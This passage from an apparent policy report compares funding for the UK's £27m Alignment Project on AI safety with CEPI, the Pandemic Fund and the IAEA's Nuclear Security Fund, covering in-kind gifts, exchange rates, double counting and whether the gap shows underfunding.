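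The IAEA records a donated item worth €3,000 or more, generally at the market price of the same or similar goods. It describes donated services in a note but doesn't record them. These rules would treat two very similar gifts of computing differently. If AWS gave the agency £5m worth of servers, they would appear in its accounts as £5m of revenue, whereas £5m in cloud credits would probably count as a service and add nothing to revenue.

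### What the IAEA receives in kind

Almost all of the IAEA's recorded contributions in kind are for the use of land and buildings, which accounted for €9.5m of the €10.2m total in 2024. Of that, €7.5m was for the agency's share of its headquarters in Vienna, which it leases from Austria for 99 years at a nominal rent of one schilling a year. The agency values the lease mainly by the yearly depreciation of the buildings, plus a notional rent for the land. The resulting figure is closer to the cost of providing the offices than to a commercial rent.

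Donated goods across all the agency's work came to only €0.7m in 2024 and €3.0m in 2023. If all of them had been for nuclear security, they would have equalled about 2% of the Nuclear Security Fund's spending in 2024. For 2023, they would have equalled 9% of the spending implied by the agency's Nuclear Security Review, or 10% of the lower audited figure. The real shares are probably much smaller, because the agency also receives equipment for its other work.

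The IAEA records all of these gifts under its regular budget and none under the group of voluntary funds that includes the Nuclear Security Fund. The fund's €33m of spending in 2024 therefore excludes gifts in kind, and would not be comparable with a total for the Alignment Project that includes computing credits.

The larger omission is probably people's time. The IAEA reports receiving a "significant amount" of donated services, including training, laboratory analysis and technical support. Donors also provide "cost-free experts", speakers and trainers, and sometimes pay for their travel. The agency spent €16.8m on consultants and experts in 2024. If the donated services were worth as much, its gifts in kind would rise from €10.2m to €27.1m, or from 4% to 10% of all voluntary contributions. That value is only an assumption, but the unrecorded gifts could easily be worth more than the recorded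 ones.

The IAEA mentions gifts of expertise, equipment and venues for nuclear security but doesn't give their value. Private organisations' contributions were mostly pledges from exhibitors at its conferences until the agency took the construction of its training centre as an opportunity to seek donated equipment. In 2024, three donors that had given nothing in the previous five years provided money or gifts in kind. A list of donors can therefore include both a country that lends a meeting room and one that gives several million euros.

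The share of nuclear security events that were co-funded, 49% in 2024 and 31% in 2023, has the same weakness, because it counts events instead of money. Suppose two training courses cost €100,000 each. Two donors each pay half of the first, while a host pays €2,000 for a room for the second and the fund pays the rest. Both courses could count as co-funded. A co-funded event may also include nothing in kind, since both donors to the first course may have given cash through the fund. The rise from 31% to 49% is good evidence that the agency combined sources more often, but it doesn't measure how much the agency received in kind.

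### Experts' time and joint testing

The International AI Safety Report depends on similar help from more than 100 experts. If each gives ten unpaid days to an edition, they contribute about 1,000 days in total. At a salary of £100,000 for 220 working days a year, that time costs about £450,000. Replacing it with consultants at £1,500 a day would cost £1.5m. The report's secretariat was estimated at £1.3m a year using the same salary, so the experts' time could be worth between about a third of that amount and slightly more than it.

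It is also hard to tell who is giving this time. A professor may write during hours that a university pays for, or at weekends. A company may pay for its researcher's time, and a government for a civil servant's. Only the civil servant's time is clearly state support, so adding the full £1.5m to a total for governments would credit them with time that others gave.

Advice to the Alignment Project's grantees is easier to assign because it comes from British government staff. If each of the 60 projects received one day of advice a month for a year, the 720 days would cost about £330,000 at the same salary, just over 1% of the £27m.

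When the American, British and Singaporean institutes jointly tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B model, each did part of the work and all three could use the results, so there was no single recipient. If each had assigned five people for two months, at the same salary, the test would have cost £250,000 in staff time, or about £83,000 per institute. The joint test could be valued at that £250,000 cost, or at the £750,000 the institutes would have spent if each had run the whole test alone. The second figure is too high if two of the institutes would not otherwise have tested the model at all.

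These amounts are small beside the computing credits. At £250,000 each, it would take 20 joint tests to equal the full AWS offer.

Access to a model that a company has not yet released is the hardest contribution to price. Nobody can buy this access, so it has no list price, and testing another model is not a true substitute. The company's direct cost may be small, and the company may also benefit, since outside testers can find faults before customers do. A record of how many days the testers had and what they could examine would be more informative than an amount in pounds.

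### Counting nothing and counting everything

The simplest policy is to leave out all gifts in kind. This matches the IAEA fund's own accounts, but it understates support for the Alignment Project. If OpenAI gives a researcher £100,000 and the researcher spends it on AWS computing, the total rises by £100,000. If AWS provides the same computing free, the total doesn't change, although the researcher can run the same experiments.

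The opposite policy is to count everything at list price. The table shows how much this could add to three totals, using the highest published value for each. The Pandemic Fund row uses countries' co-investment in its projects, which is only partly in kind.

| Body | Total without these contributions | Highest published value | Possible increase |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Alignment Project | £27m | £5m | 19% |
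| IAEA, all voluntary contributions | €248.4m | €10.2m | 4% |
| Pandemic Fund | $1.4bn | $4.0bn | 286% |

Counting outside donors' gifts in kind at their published prices favours the Alignment Project, which has received a large priced gift. The IAEA gains less, partly because it has not priced its donated expertise. If countries' contributions to their own projects also count, the Pandemic Fund gains far more than either, and the AI safety money looks smaller by comparison than if no contributions in kind were counted.

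It makes sense to treat the credits and the co-investment differently, because AWS is offering computing to other people's research, while a health ministry that assigns its own nurses to its own project has not given them to anyone. Counting only what passes from one organisation to another would include the credits but exclude most of the co-investment. It would also exclude the joint test of Llama, since each institute kept control of its own staff.

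Counting contributions at list price also gives companies credit for raising their prices. If a company doubled its prices and offered the same number of computing hours, its £5m gift would be counted as £10m, although researchers would receive nothing more.

### Reporting gifts separately

The IAEA's accounts are a workable model. They list voluntary cash and gifts in kind on separate lines and cover donated services in a note. A similar record for the Alignment Project would list cash grants first, then computing and days of staff help. It would show how much computing was offered and how much was used, both at a stated price and in hours on a named type of chip. Readers could apply their own prices to the physical quantities, which would stay meaningful after prices changed.

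Recording every hour of advice would take more effort than it is worth. The IAEA's €3,000 threshold avoids this problem for goods, and the project could set a threshold for all gifts at, say, 1% of its cash total, or £270,000 on £27m. The AWS credits would be well above it, while a few days of advice to one research group would not need an entry.

Until such a record exists, the cash comparison should exclude the credits. If the £27m includes them, the comparison should subtract them at the price used to count them. The £5m is best shown beside the result as an offer. Treating it this way changes the final ratios far less than the choice between pledges and spending.

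## How large is the gap when the figures are put on the same basis?

CEPI's total since it began is about 117 times the Alignment Project's £27m. Per year and excluding COVID money, donors' pledges to CEPI are roughly 7 to 13 times the AI safety money. The IAEA's Nuclear Security Fund spends about as much in a year as the Alignment Project awarded in its only round.

### Exchange rates and prices

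The comparison uses exchange rates for 30 June 2025 throughout, taken from the World Bank's accounts for the Pandemic Fund. On that day the World Bank valued £15m in unpaid contributions from Britain at $20.55m and €200m in unpaid contributions from the EU at $234.49m. A pound was therefore worth $1.37 and a euro about $1.17, so the £27m was worth $37.0m.

Press reports from February 2026 gave lower dollar values for the same £27m. GovConExec, a news site for American government contractors, put it at more than $36.3m, and Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* put it at $34m. CEPI's $4,327.7m is 117 times $37.0m, 119 times $36.3m and 127 times $34m, so the choice of dollar value changes the ratio by at most 9%. The $34m probably comes from an old exchange rate, since it implies $1.26 to the pound, while the UK government's valuation of OpenAI's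 $7.5m grant at £5.6m implies $1.34.

Exchange rates matter more when two amounts are close. The Nuclear Security Fund's 2024 spending of €33.2m was worth about $36m at that year's rate, slightly less than the Alignment Project's $37.0m. At the June 2025 rate it was worth $38.9m, slightly more. Converting the two amounts at rates from different dates can therefore change which one looks larger.

This report uses CEPI's published dollar figures, converted at the exchange rate on the day of each pledge. The UK's 2022 pledge of £160m, which Devex reported as $211m, would be worth $219m at the June 2025 rate. A 4% difference has little effect on a ratio above 100.

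These amounts are not adjusted for inflation. Adjusting them would widen the gap, because CEPI's older money bought more than the same sum would buy now. If prices rose by 25% between the middle of CEPI's first period and 2025, the $2,112m for that period would be worth $2,640m in 2025 money. That would raise CEPI's total to about $4.86bn and the ratio from 117 to 131.

### The combined table

In the table, "promised" covers everything donors have pledged, signed for or paid, and the state money is counted the same way. CEPI's totals are from April 2026, the Pandemic Fund's from June 2025, the Nuclear Security Fund's from 2024 and the Alignment Project's from February 2026.

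| | Total promised | Total paid in | State money only | Yearly expenditure | Loosely restricted money |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CEPI | $4,328m | | $3,741m | $310m to $320m (estimate) | |
| Pandemic Fund | $2,672m | $1,732m | $2,635m | | $1,615m (balance held) |
| Nuclear Security Fund | | | | $38.9m | $4.6m (one year's contributions) |
| Alignment Project | $37.0m | | at most $29.3m | | |

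CEPI has no paid-in figure because its "contributions" appear to include instalments that donors have signed for but not yet paid. Its totals separate COVID money from core money, but they don't separate money it can spend freely from money with conditions.

The Pandemic Fund has no yearly expenditure figure because the organisations running its projects have reported only a cumulative total, $14.6m by June 2024. The nearest yearly figure is the $139.4m that the trustee transferred for projects in the year to June 2025.

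The IAEA says 48 member states have contributed to the Nuclear Security Fund since it began, but its Nuclear Security Review does not give the total they contributed or how much of the fund's money came from private donors. The Alignment Project has published no accounts, so its row has only the announced total and the upper limit on the governments' share.

The two figures for loosely restricted money are not directly comparable, because one is a balance built up over several years and the other is a single year's income. The World Bank lists the Pandemic Fund's whole balance as held "with no restrictions", although the board had already approved $640m of it for particular uses. The IAEA's $4.6m (€3.9m) is what donors gave in one year for use anywhere in its nuclear security programme.

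### CEPI's total against the £27m

The simplest ratio divides the two headline totals, $4,328m by $37.0m, and comes to 117. Since April 2026, the EU, Singapore, Norway and the UK have promised CEPI up to about $340m more, which would raise the ratio to about 126.

Excluding COVID money has a larger effect in the other direction. Without the $1,729m for COVID vaccines, CEPI's total falls to $2,599m and the ratio to 70. If the $1,729m still includes the $236m that CEPI later moved to other work, adding that amount back raises the ratio to 77.

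The lower ratios are better for comparing what donors pay before a disaster. Nobody has yet had to raise emergency money for an AI disaster on the scale of COVID, so the AI side has no comparable money to include. The ratio of 117 is still correct for everything donors have promised the two bodies.

### State money against state money

The gap is wider when private donors are excluded. Public investors account for $3,741m of CEPI's total. Governments can have given the Alignment Project at most £21.4m ($29.3m), the amount left after subtracting OpenAI's £5.6m. Public funding for CEPI is therefore at least 128 times public funding for the Alignment Project.

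CEPI's total is 117 times the AI total with private donors included. The ratio is higher without them, because private donors supplied 14% of CEPI's money, whereas OpenAI alone supplied 21% of the Alignment Project's. The ratio rises more for the Pandemic Fund, which has very little private money, from 72 to at least 90.

The true ratios could be much higher, because the $29.3m still includes cash from the other private backers. Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost* lists eight besides OpenAI and Microsoft. The next table shows how the ratio for CEPI changes with different assumptions about their share.

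| Assumption about the £27m | Governments' money | CEPI's state money as a multiple |
|---|---:|---:|
| OpenAI was the only private source of cash | £21.4m | 128 |
| It also includes £5m of AWS computing credits | £16.4m | 167 |
| Private backers gave half of the £21.4m | £10.7m | 255 |

A looser definition of AI safety lowers CEPI's multiple. Adding what the American, Australian and South Korean governments promised in 2024 for research on AI-generated content raises the state total to $41.7m and reduces the multiple to 90. This requires counting four years of South Korean money and assuming that the United States paid its $3.8m.

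Removing COVID money also lowers the ratio. States have given or promised between $2.0bn and $2.6bn of CEPI's core money, which is 69 to 89 times the Alignment Project's £21.4m ($29.3m). But if private backers gave half of the £21.4m, the ratio of state money would be between 137 and 177. The project has not published the private share, so it is unclear whether states have promised CEPI more than a hundred times as much non-COVID money as they have given the project.

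### Awards against awards

The Alignment Project says it has awarded its £27m, so the fairest comparison is with what another fund has awarded. The Pandemic Fund has awarded about $1.4bn in three rounds, or 38 times as much. Using a figure from a different stage of the Pandemic Fund's accounts would change that ratio greatly.

| Pandemic Fund figure | Amount | Multiple of the £27m |
|---|---:|---:|
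| Pledged, signed for or paid by June 2025 | $2,672m | 72 |
| Paid in by June 2025 | $1,732m | 47 |
| Awarded by February 2026 | $1.4bn | 38 |
| Transferred for projects by June 2025 | $225m | 6 |
| Spent on project activities by June 2024 | $14.6m | 0.4 |

The last two multiples are too low because they compare money that the Pandemic Fund has transferred with money that the Alignment Project has only awarded. The project's backers still hold some of the £27m, as they normally pay grantees monthly in arrears.

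The 38-fold gap compares three Pandemic Fund rounds with one Alignment Project round. The Pandemic Fund awarded $338m in its first round and $547m in its second, which are nine and 15 times the Alignment Project's first round.

The comparison between first rounds is probably the closest match available for any of the three funds. Both bodies were new and had invited applications from many countries, and both figures are for money awarded. The remaining difference is that the Pandemic Fund had collected over $1.1bn in cash before choosing its first projects, while the Alignment Project may have awarded everything its backers had promised.

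### CEPI's core money per year

CEPI has been collecting money for much longer than the Alignment Project, which explains part of the difference between their totals. Donors have given or promised CEPI about $2,491m in core money for the ten years from 2017 to 2026, an average of $249m a year.

The AI figure is harder to turn into a yearly amount because the 60 projects vary in length. The four Canadian grants that Brooks describes run for one or two years, and the guidance for other projects ranged from 4 to 24 months. Even if some grants last only six months, the yearly figure can't exceed £27m, the total for the whole round. If all the grants lasted 24 months, it would be £13.5m.

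The table compares the AI money with the amount donors promised CEPI for core work and with the estimate of what CEPI has spent on it.

| If the AI grants lasted | AI money per year | CEPI's core promises ($249m a year) | CEPI's core spending ($140m to $170m a year) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 12 months | $37.0m | 7 times | 4 to 5 times |
| 18 months | $24.7m | 10 times | 6 to 7 times |
| 24 months | $18.5m | 13 times | 8 to 9 times |

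The yearly ratios are far below 117 for two reasons. Removing COVID money reduces the ratio to 70. The larger reduction, to between 7 and 13, then comes from spreading CEPI's core money over ten years and the AI grants over one or two.

The pledges are the better match for the AI awards, because the spending estimate leaves out money that CEPI is carrying into its next period. The estimate is still useful as a cautious lower figure. Comparing it with the AI awards tends to make AI funding look relatively larger, since a grantee may finish late or spend less than its full award.

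All the yearly ratios also depend on the grant period being typical. If no second round follows, the AI money falls to zero when the last grant ends, while CEPI has already raised money for the years to 2031. Averaged from the project's launch in July 2025 to February 2028, when a 24-month grant that began in March 2026 would end, the AI money comes to about $14m a year. CEPI's core promises would then be 17 times as large.

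### One year of nuclear security against one round of AI grants

The Nuclear Security Fund spent €33.2m in 2024, or $38.9m. That is only 5% more than the Alignment Project's $37.0m.

The two amounts are close partly because of the year chosen. The fund spent about €15m in 2020, less than half the £27m AI round. Its average for 2020 to 2024 was about €26m, or $31m, which is also less than the round. The last year with both the IAEA's own spending figure and audited accounts to check it against is 2024, although an EEAS statement refers to a Nuclear Security Review for 2026.

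The two bodies' spending will differ much more over several years. From 2020 to 2024 the Nuclear Security Fund spent about €132m ($155m), more than four times the AI round, even though the period includes the worst pandemic year. A second AI round of the same size would halve that ratio.

The nuclear fund also spends more per year when the AI grants are spread over their length. It spends 1.6 times as much if the grants last 18 months and twice as much if they last 24 months. Adding the estimated nuclear security share of the IAEA's regular budget would increase the fund's lead by about another quarter.

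The Alignment Project's £27m is eight times the $4.6m in loosely restricted money that donors gave the IAEA in 2024. However, this comparison excludes tied money from the nuclear figure but not from the AI figure. Canada restricted its AI money to Canadian researchers, and the conditions on most of the rest are unknown. The eightfold difference therefore reflects how tightly donors control the nuclear fund more than the relative size of the two programmes.

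### Adding co-financing to a fund's own money

The largest error comes from treating the Pandemic Fund's $11.5bn "portfolio" as money in the fund. That figure includes $10.1bn that Pandemic Fund (2026) describes as "unlocked" by the grants, which never passed through the fund. Counting it makes the fund 311 times the size of the Alignment Project, compared with 38 times for the grants alone.

A comparison could include co-financing as long as it did so on both sides. The Pandemic Fund's portfolio can include a development bank's health loan because the loan supports the same plans as a grant from the fund. AI companies do their own alignment research, and some of it resembles the work the Alignment Project supports. A research executive at OpenAI told Computer Weekly that the company's grant to the project "complements our internal alignment work". By similar reasoning, a portfolio for the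 project could include OpenAI's own research.

If the Alignment Project's backers and grantees counted £195m of their own research in this way, the project's portfolio would be £222m. The Pandemic Fund's $11.5bn would then be 38 times as large, the same ratio as for grants. The ratio appears to grow from 38 to 311 only because the Pandemic Fund publishes a figure for its partners' money and the Alignment Project doesn't.

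The Alignment Project's computing credits raise the same problem on a much smaller scale. Adding all £5m of them to the £27m would reduce CEPI's ratio from 117 to 99.

### Counting the same money twice

Double counting is a risk whenever a total includes both a donor's spending and the income of the fund that receives it. For example, the EU's €73.7m for CEPI comes from Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, so it could appear both in a list of EU research grants and in CEPI's income. CEPI describes the EU's Horizon support as "co-funding", which makes it easy to mistake for separate money spent alongside CEPI's own.

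At the June 2025 rate, €73.7m is worth $86m, more than twice the value of the whole Alignment Project. Counting it twice on the pandemic side would raise the ratio only from 117 to 119, because CEPI is so large.

The same mistake would matter more for the Pandemic Fund. The European Commission has signed commitments for €427m, which is $482m in the trustee's accounts, counting the dollars received plus the unpaid balance. Listing this as EU spending on pandemics and then adding the Pandemic Fund's total would count it twice, raising the ratio of pandemic money to AI money from 72 to 85.

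Totals can also double-count money that national governments pay into the EU's budget. The EEAS calls the EU and its member states "major contributors" to the Nuclear Security Fund. A correct joint total adds Germany's own gift to the EU's gift, but leaves out the share of Germany's EU payments that helped finance the EU's gift.

Money can also be counted twice when donors pay through an intermediary. Center for Global Development's *Mind the Gap* found this problem in the latest fundraising round of Gavi, which funds vaccines in poorer countries. Gavi reported over $9bn for 2026 to 2030, but that included leftover COVID money and earlier promises to IFFIm, the bond scheme that also raises money for CEPI. Norway's promise of 8bn kroner, for example, included 3bn it still owed IFFIm under an earlier pledge. Adding the 8bn to Norway's 10bn pledge from the previous round gives 18bn, but Norway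 promised only 15bn across the two rounds.

A list that counted pledges to IFFIm alongside CEPI's income could also count the same money twice. The safest method is to count money only where it enters the last fund in the chain.

The AI safety total is small enough that a single double count can badly distort it. Computer Weekly describes the £27m as money for "the AI Security Institute's work", which could lead a reader to add it to the institute's planned 2025/26 budget of £66m and get £93m. But if the institute pays for £15m of the project's grants from its own budget, the correct total is £78m. The £15m counted twice is more than half of the project's £27m.

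### Comparing a founding total with one year

Comparing one body's all-time funding with a single year of another's can make the gap look larger or smaller. If the AI grants last 18 months, they provide $24.7m a year. CEPI's full $4,328m is 175 times that, whereas its core promises are ten times the AI money when both are expressed per year.

The opposite mistake is to compare one year of nuclear funding with the total for AI, which makes the two programmes look equal. The Nuclear Security Fund's $38.9m covers one year out of more than twenty, while the £27m is everything the Alignment Project has announced. The comparison is useful for judging the size of a programme in a given year, but not how much states have put into each problem over time.

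### Which conclusions depend on the method?

CEPI's core spending is larger than the pooled AI money even when every choice favours the AI side. The lowest estimate of that spending is $140m a year. The most generous AI total is about $60m, which counts the £27m, the AWS credits at list price, and all the promises for research on AI-generated content, including those from private funders and four years of South Korean money. If all of that is treated as one year's money, CEPI's spending is still more than twice as large.

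The Pandemic Fund is also larger than international funding for AI safety, whether measured by pledges, cash received or awards. Its smallest funding round was more than five times the same generous total for AI safety. Excluding private money widens the gap, as it does for CEPI, and no plausible exchange rate or inflation adjustment would change the order.

The amount projects have spent is much less certain. The Pandemic Fund's first projects had used $14.6m by June 2024, almost a year after winning their awards. If all the AI projects began in March 2026, their funders would have paid out between $9m and $18m by the end of that September, depending on whether the grants last one year or two. The AI projects could have used money about as quickly in their early months, although their awards were only a ninth as large. The Pandemic Fund's projects have almost certainly spent much more by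 now, because they have had two more years and later rounds have added many more projects.

Whether the Nuclear Security Fund is larger than the Alignment Project depends on the periods compared. The fund's 2024 spending is slightly larger than the project's whole grant round, but its average annual spending for 2020 to 2024 is smaller. The fund is clearly larger if its spending is totalled over five years, or if the project's grants are spread over 18 months or more.

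The claim that pandemic money exceeds AI safety money by more than a hundred to one is true for CEPI's full total. It is also true for CEPI's state money, unless research on AI-generated content counts as AI safety. Without COVID money, the ratio for CEPI's total falls below a hundred to one, and no yearly comparison on the same basis comes close to a hundred to one. The claim is also false for the Pandemic Fund, unless private backers gave the Alignment Project much more than OpenAI's £5.6m or the count includes the $10.1bn that never passed through the fund.

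## Does the gap show that AI safety is underfunded?

The gap alone does not show that AI safety is underfunded. Governments jointly spend far less on AI safety than on pandemic preparedness, but the same gap could exist if safety research were cheap, if governments preferred to fund it nationally, or if more money would achieve little. A more direct argument for spending more starts from the size of the risk and the value of human life, and does not depend on the comparison with pandemic funding. Its weakness is that nobody knows how much the extra money would reduce the risk.

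### The argument and its critics

The argument from the gap runs as follows:

1. AI could do as much harm as a pandemic or an act of nuclear terrorism.
2. The more seriously governments take a risk, the more they jointly spend on it.
3. Governments jointly spend far less on AI safety than on the older risks.
4. Governments therefore neglect AI safety.

The spending claim is true for pandemics but doubtful for nuclear security, where one year's spending from the IAEA's fund is about the same as the Alignment Project's only funding round.

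In *The AI Belief-Consistency Letter*, Lee makes a similar argument about national budgets. The letter compares about $800bn of American military spending with $0.1bn for AI safety, and concludes that anyone who accepts this 8,000-fold difference must also believe that AI is 8,000 times less dangerous than military threats. But the $0.1bn is the low end of a global estimate, so the ratio compares one country's military spending with the whole world's spending on AI safety. Using the $10m that Lee gives for the American AI Safety Institute would raise the ratio to 80,000.

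Several commenters rejected Lee's reasoning. One pointed out that spending on two causes need not be proportional to their risks. Another argued that the effect of additional spending matters more, and a third doubted that anyone knew how to buy AI safety. Lee replied that an army whose tanks had become useless against swarms of drones would keep paying for research even if every defence had failed so far. Lee also argued that if there is a 50% chance that AI safety spending works as well as military spending, its expected benefit is at least half as large. This is a good reason to pay for exploratory research, but the 50% is a guess.

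*The non-EA argument for increasing funding for AI safety* compares AI safety with foreign aid. ("EA" is effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources.) Rich countries give up some income to save strangers' lives, so the post argues that they should also pay to protect those people, and themselves, from AI. The post estimates American spending on AI safety at $1bn to $2bn a year but gives no source. That is about ten times Lee's estimate for the whole world, so the size of the supposed neglect is uncertain.

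### Are the risks of similar size?

A rough comparison of expected deaths suggests that the risks from AI and pandemics could be similar. Lee cites a forecasting tournament in which the median superforecaster (someone with a strong record of predictions) gave a 2.13% chance that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100. With eight billion people alive, that is an expected 17 million deaths, or about 220,000 a year from the time of the forecast. The median AI expert gave 12%, or about 1.2 million expected deaths a year.

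The WHO and World Bank's *Analysis of Pandemic Preparedness and Response (PPR) architecture, financing needs* (2022) cites a modelled estimate of 2.5% to 3.3% for the yearly chance that a virus with Covid's potential passes from animals to people. If each such event killed seven million people, roughly the recorded toll of Covid, expected deaths would be 175,000 to 230,000 a year.

The two risks are therefore about equal by the superforecasters' estimate, while AI is five to seven times worse by the experts' estimate. Both calculations leave out the worst cases, such as a pandemic far deadlier than Covid or an AI disaster that kills everyone. The AI probabilities are also opinions about something that has never happened, whereas the pandemic model can use data from past outbreaks.

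The comparison with nuclear security is weaker. Sabotaging a nuclear power plant or stealing a radiation source would probably kill far fewer people than Covid did. The risks also overlap, because AI could help somebody design a deadly virus. Vaccines and disease surveillance would give some protection against that, so part of the pandemic money also reduces the risk from AI.

### Does joint spending measure how seriously states take a risk?

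National governments pay for most of their own protection. The WHO and World Bank estimated that domestic budgets and development banks provided $14.1bn a year for pandemic preparedness, compared with $0.6bn from multilateral health agencies. The larger figure is based on the assumption that countries spend 3% of their health budgets on preparedness, but national spending would still be well ahead at 1%. The pattern is similar in AI safety, where Britain's annual budget for its own institute is more than twice the Alignment Project's total funding.

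Joint funds are most useful when the countries that need protection cannot afford it. Low- and lower-middle-income countries receive 79% of the Pandemic Fund's single-country grants, according to Basu. The fund is therefore partly a form of aid. Most advanced AI development takes place in rich countries, which can pay for research at home. This difference may explain some of the gap, even if donors are equally worried about both risks. Companies and foundations also pay for AI safety research, so low government funding does not necessarily leave the best projects without money.

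Attention can also fall while a danger remains. Holgate (2025), in *Sustaining Attention on the Security of Nuclear Materials and Facilities*, writes that governments have lost interest in nuclear security since 2016, when world leaders held the last of four summits on it. She argues that Covid drew attention and money away from nuclear security and towards biological threats. Meanwhile, Russia attacked Ukrainian nuclear sites and the world lost track of 400kg of Iran's highly enriched uranium.

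Her account only partly fits the IAEA's figures. She describes the Nuclear Security Fund's resources and group of donors as shrinking, but both the fund's spending and contributions to it grew in 2024. She may have had the American cuts of 2025 in mind. She also attributes some of the lost interest to earlier work that permanently removed many of the risks. Lower spending can therefore mean that a problem has shrunk, that governments have become distracted, or both.

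### The funds at the same age

The Alignment Project opened with far more money than the Nuclear Security Fund did. In March 2002, the IAEA listed specific pledges that add up to about $4.6m, including $1.2m from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a private organisation. The $4.6m would be roughly $8m at today's prices, compared with $22m for the AI project. The IAEA thought it needed $12m a year for its programmes and another $20m a year for urgent security upgrades.

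CEPI began with $460m in January 2017 (World Economic Forum, *CEPI Initiative Aims to Prepare Vaccines to Speed Up Global Response*, 2017). The Gates Foundation and Wellcome each promised $100m of this over five years (Fortune, 2017), which leaves $260m from Germany, Japan and Norway. Those three governments put in 12 times as much as all the Alignment Project's first backers combined. The Pandemic Fund started with $1.4bn (Gold, *Pandemic preparedness fund launches with $1.4 billion in pledges*, 2022).

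The table also gives a later total for each body, taken from IAEA (2003), Devex's *CEPI a year in*, Santhosh's *Pandemic Fund by World Bank draws over $700 million from US, Germany* (2024), and the UK AI Security Institute.

| Body | Launch | Promised at launch | Later total | Recent disaster |
|---|---|---:|---:|---|
| Nuclear Security Fund | March 2002 | $4.6m | over $12m (January 2003) | September 11 attacks |
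| CEPI | January 2017 | $460m | $625m (January 2018) | Ebola in West Africa |
| Pandemic Fund | September 2022 | $1.4bn | $2bn (2023) | Covid |
| Alignment Project | July 2025 | $22m | $37m (February 2026) | none comparable |

Comparing the funds at launch removes the older funds' advantage of age, but the health funds still started out much larger. Compared with the Alignment Project's opening pledges, the Pandemic Fund's were 64 times as large and CEPI's were 21 times as large.

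All three older funds followed a disaster. The IAEA drew up its plan within months of the September 11 attacks, although the attackers used no nuclear material. Norway's prime minister told the World Economic Forum that CEPI had grown out of the slow response to Ebola. The Pandemic Fund raised the most money of the three, and it followed the most directly damaging disaster. Covid had killed people and damaged economies in every donor country.

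Four cases are too few to separate the effect of a past disaster on funding from the effect of the work's cost. The AI project also raised more than the nuclear fund, although no comparable disaster preceded it. But if governments pay mainly after a disaster has hurt them, their spending is a poor measure of future danger. The gap would then be weaker evidence that AI safety is underfunded, but there would be a different reason to expect too little money for a danger that has not yet caused a disaster.

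The Pandemic Fund's second round of fundraising was not secure, even after Covid. The Independent Panel's *Financing Pandemic Readiness* (2025) warned that the fund's viability was uncertain if the United States did not pay its share, though the danger was mainly to later grants.

### What the money has to buy

Preparing for a pandemic requires laboratories, equipment and many staff, while a mathematician studying alignment needs a salary and perhaps some computing time. Basu says the Pandemic Fund's grants have helped more than 12,000 health facilities improve surveillance and diagnosis, and have trained over 140,000 health workers. CEPI, which pays for vaccine trials, has spent a little over $3bn and backed more than 50 vaccine candidates, an average of at most about $64m each.

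The Pandemic Fund supports 67 projects, slightly more than the Alignment Project's 60. Its average grant is about $21m, compared with about $620,000 for the Alignment Project. Almost all of the 38-fold difference in total awards comes from the size of the grants. If each grant covers what its project needs, the difference is not evidence that AI researchers are short of money.

However, the first round's limit of £1m may have kept out more expensive AI research. Experiments on the largest models need a lot of computing power, and researchers who know the limit will propose something smaller. The average grant is therefore a poor guide to how much money the field could use.

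### How much health money is aimed at catastrophe?

Some of the health money pays for work on outbreaks that are unlikely to become global disasters. CEPI's first targets were three known diseases, as CIDRAP News' *New $460 million effort takes aim at MERS, Lassa, Nipah* reported. The Pandemic Fund's grants have helped Mongolia detect anthrax and Rwanda contain Marburg virus. They also support work on antibiotic-resistant infections, which kill people every year.

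The same laboratory may test for ordinary influenza one week and an unknown virus the next, so there is no obvious way to divide its cost between the two. The share of the money that protects against catastrophe could be as high as 100%, because every part of the system might help to catch the next pandemic. The lowest defensible share is what governments would save by preparing only for ordinary outbreaks, which could be small. The table shows how different shares would change two of the comparisons, assuming the AI grants last 18 months on average.

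| Share aimed at catastrophe | Pandemic Fund awards compared with the £27m | CEPI's core promises per year compared with the AI money |
|---|---:|---:|
| 100% | 38 times | 10 times |
| 50% | 19 times | 5 times |
| 25% | 9 times | 2.5 times |
| 10% | 4 times | equal |

The Pandemic Fund's spending on catastrophic risk would be as low as the AI money only if less than 3% of its awards were aimed at catastrophe, which is unlikely for a fund created to prevent another Covid. CEPI's yearly lead is less certain, but its core work includes making vaccines quickly against unknown viruses, which probably takes more than a tenth of its money. Its research on diseases such as MERS can also help, because coronaviruses cause both MERS and Covid.

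A fair comparison would apply the same discount to the AI grants. The Stanford project to make AI training more predictable, for example, could also help companies build better ordinary products. If only half of the AI money is aimed at preventing catastrophe, all the multiples in the table double.

### What the number of applicants can show

Countries asked the Pandemic Fund for more than six times the available money over its first three rounds, according to Basu. The UK AI Security Institute received over 800 applications for the Alignment Project and funded 60, or about one in 13. These ratios cannot be used to compare demand, because the first is based on amounts of money and the second on numbers of applications.

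The 800 AI applicants would have requested between £40m, if all had asked for the £50,000 minimum, and £800m, if all had asked for the £1m maximum. That is 1.5 to 30 times the £27m, and the Pandemic Fund's sixfold ratio falls well inside that range. The two programmes match more closely when compared by number of proposals, since the Pandemic Fund's first round funded about one in nine.

Excess demand is weak evidence of need. A grant is free money, so people will apply even if their project is only slightly useful. They may also ask for more than they need if they expect the funder to cut their budget. The institute turned down about 700 AI proposals at the first stage after judging their relevance, feasibility and other qualities. Many of these may not have been worth funding, however large the institute's budget.

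The 41 proposals that reached the shortlist but received no grant are more informative. At the average award, funding all of them would have cost about £18m. OpenAI's grant funded extra projects that had already passed review, which suggests that a shortage of money, rather than of good ideas, limited the first round at that point. It is less clear whether the remaining 41 were also good enough, or whether some later found money elsewhere.

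### How much would be enough?

The usual estimate is that work on pandemics needs an extra $10.5bn a year in international money. To get this figure, WHO and the World Bank first estimated a total need of $31.1bn a year, of which $26.4bn was for work within countries and $4.7bn for regional and global work. They then estimated how much of the total existing sources would cover.

For work within countries, they assumed that international donors should cover all of the need in low-income countries, 60% in lower-middle-income countries and 20% in upper-middle-income ones. After allowing for what governments already spent, the gap was $7.0bn. For regional and global work, they assumed that existing institutions would cover a quarter of the need, which left $3.5bn. If governments spend 1% of their health budgets on preparedness instead of the assumed 3%, the total gap rises to $12.8bn.

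The Pandemic Fund has awarded about $470m a year since 2023, roughly 4% of the $10.5bn. By this standard, pandemic preparedness is also badly underfunded, so matching its budget would be a poor goal for AI safety.

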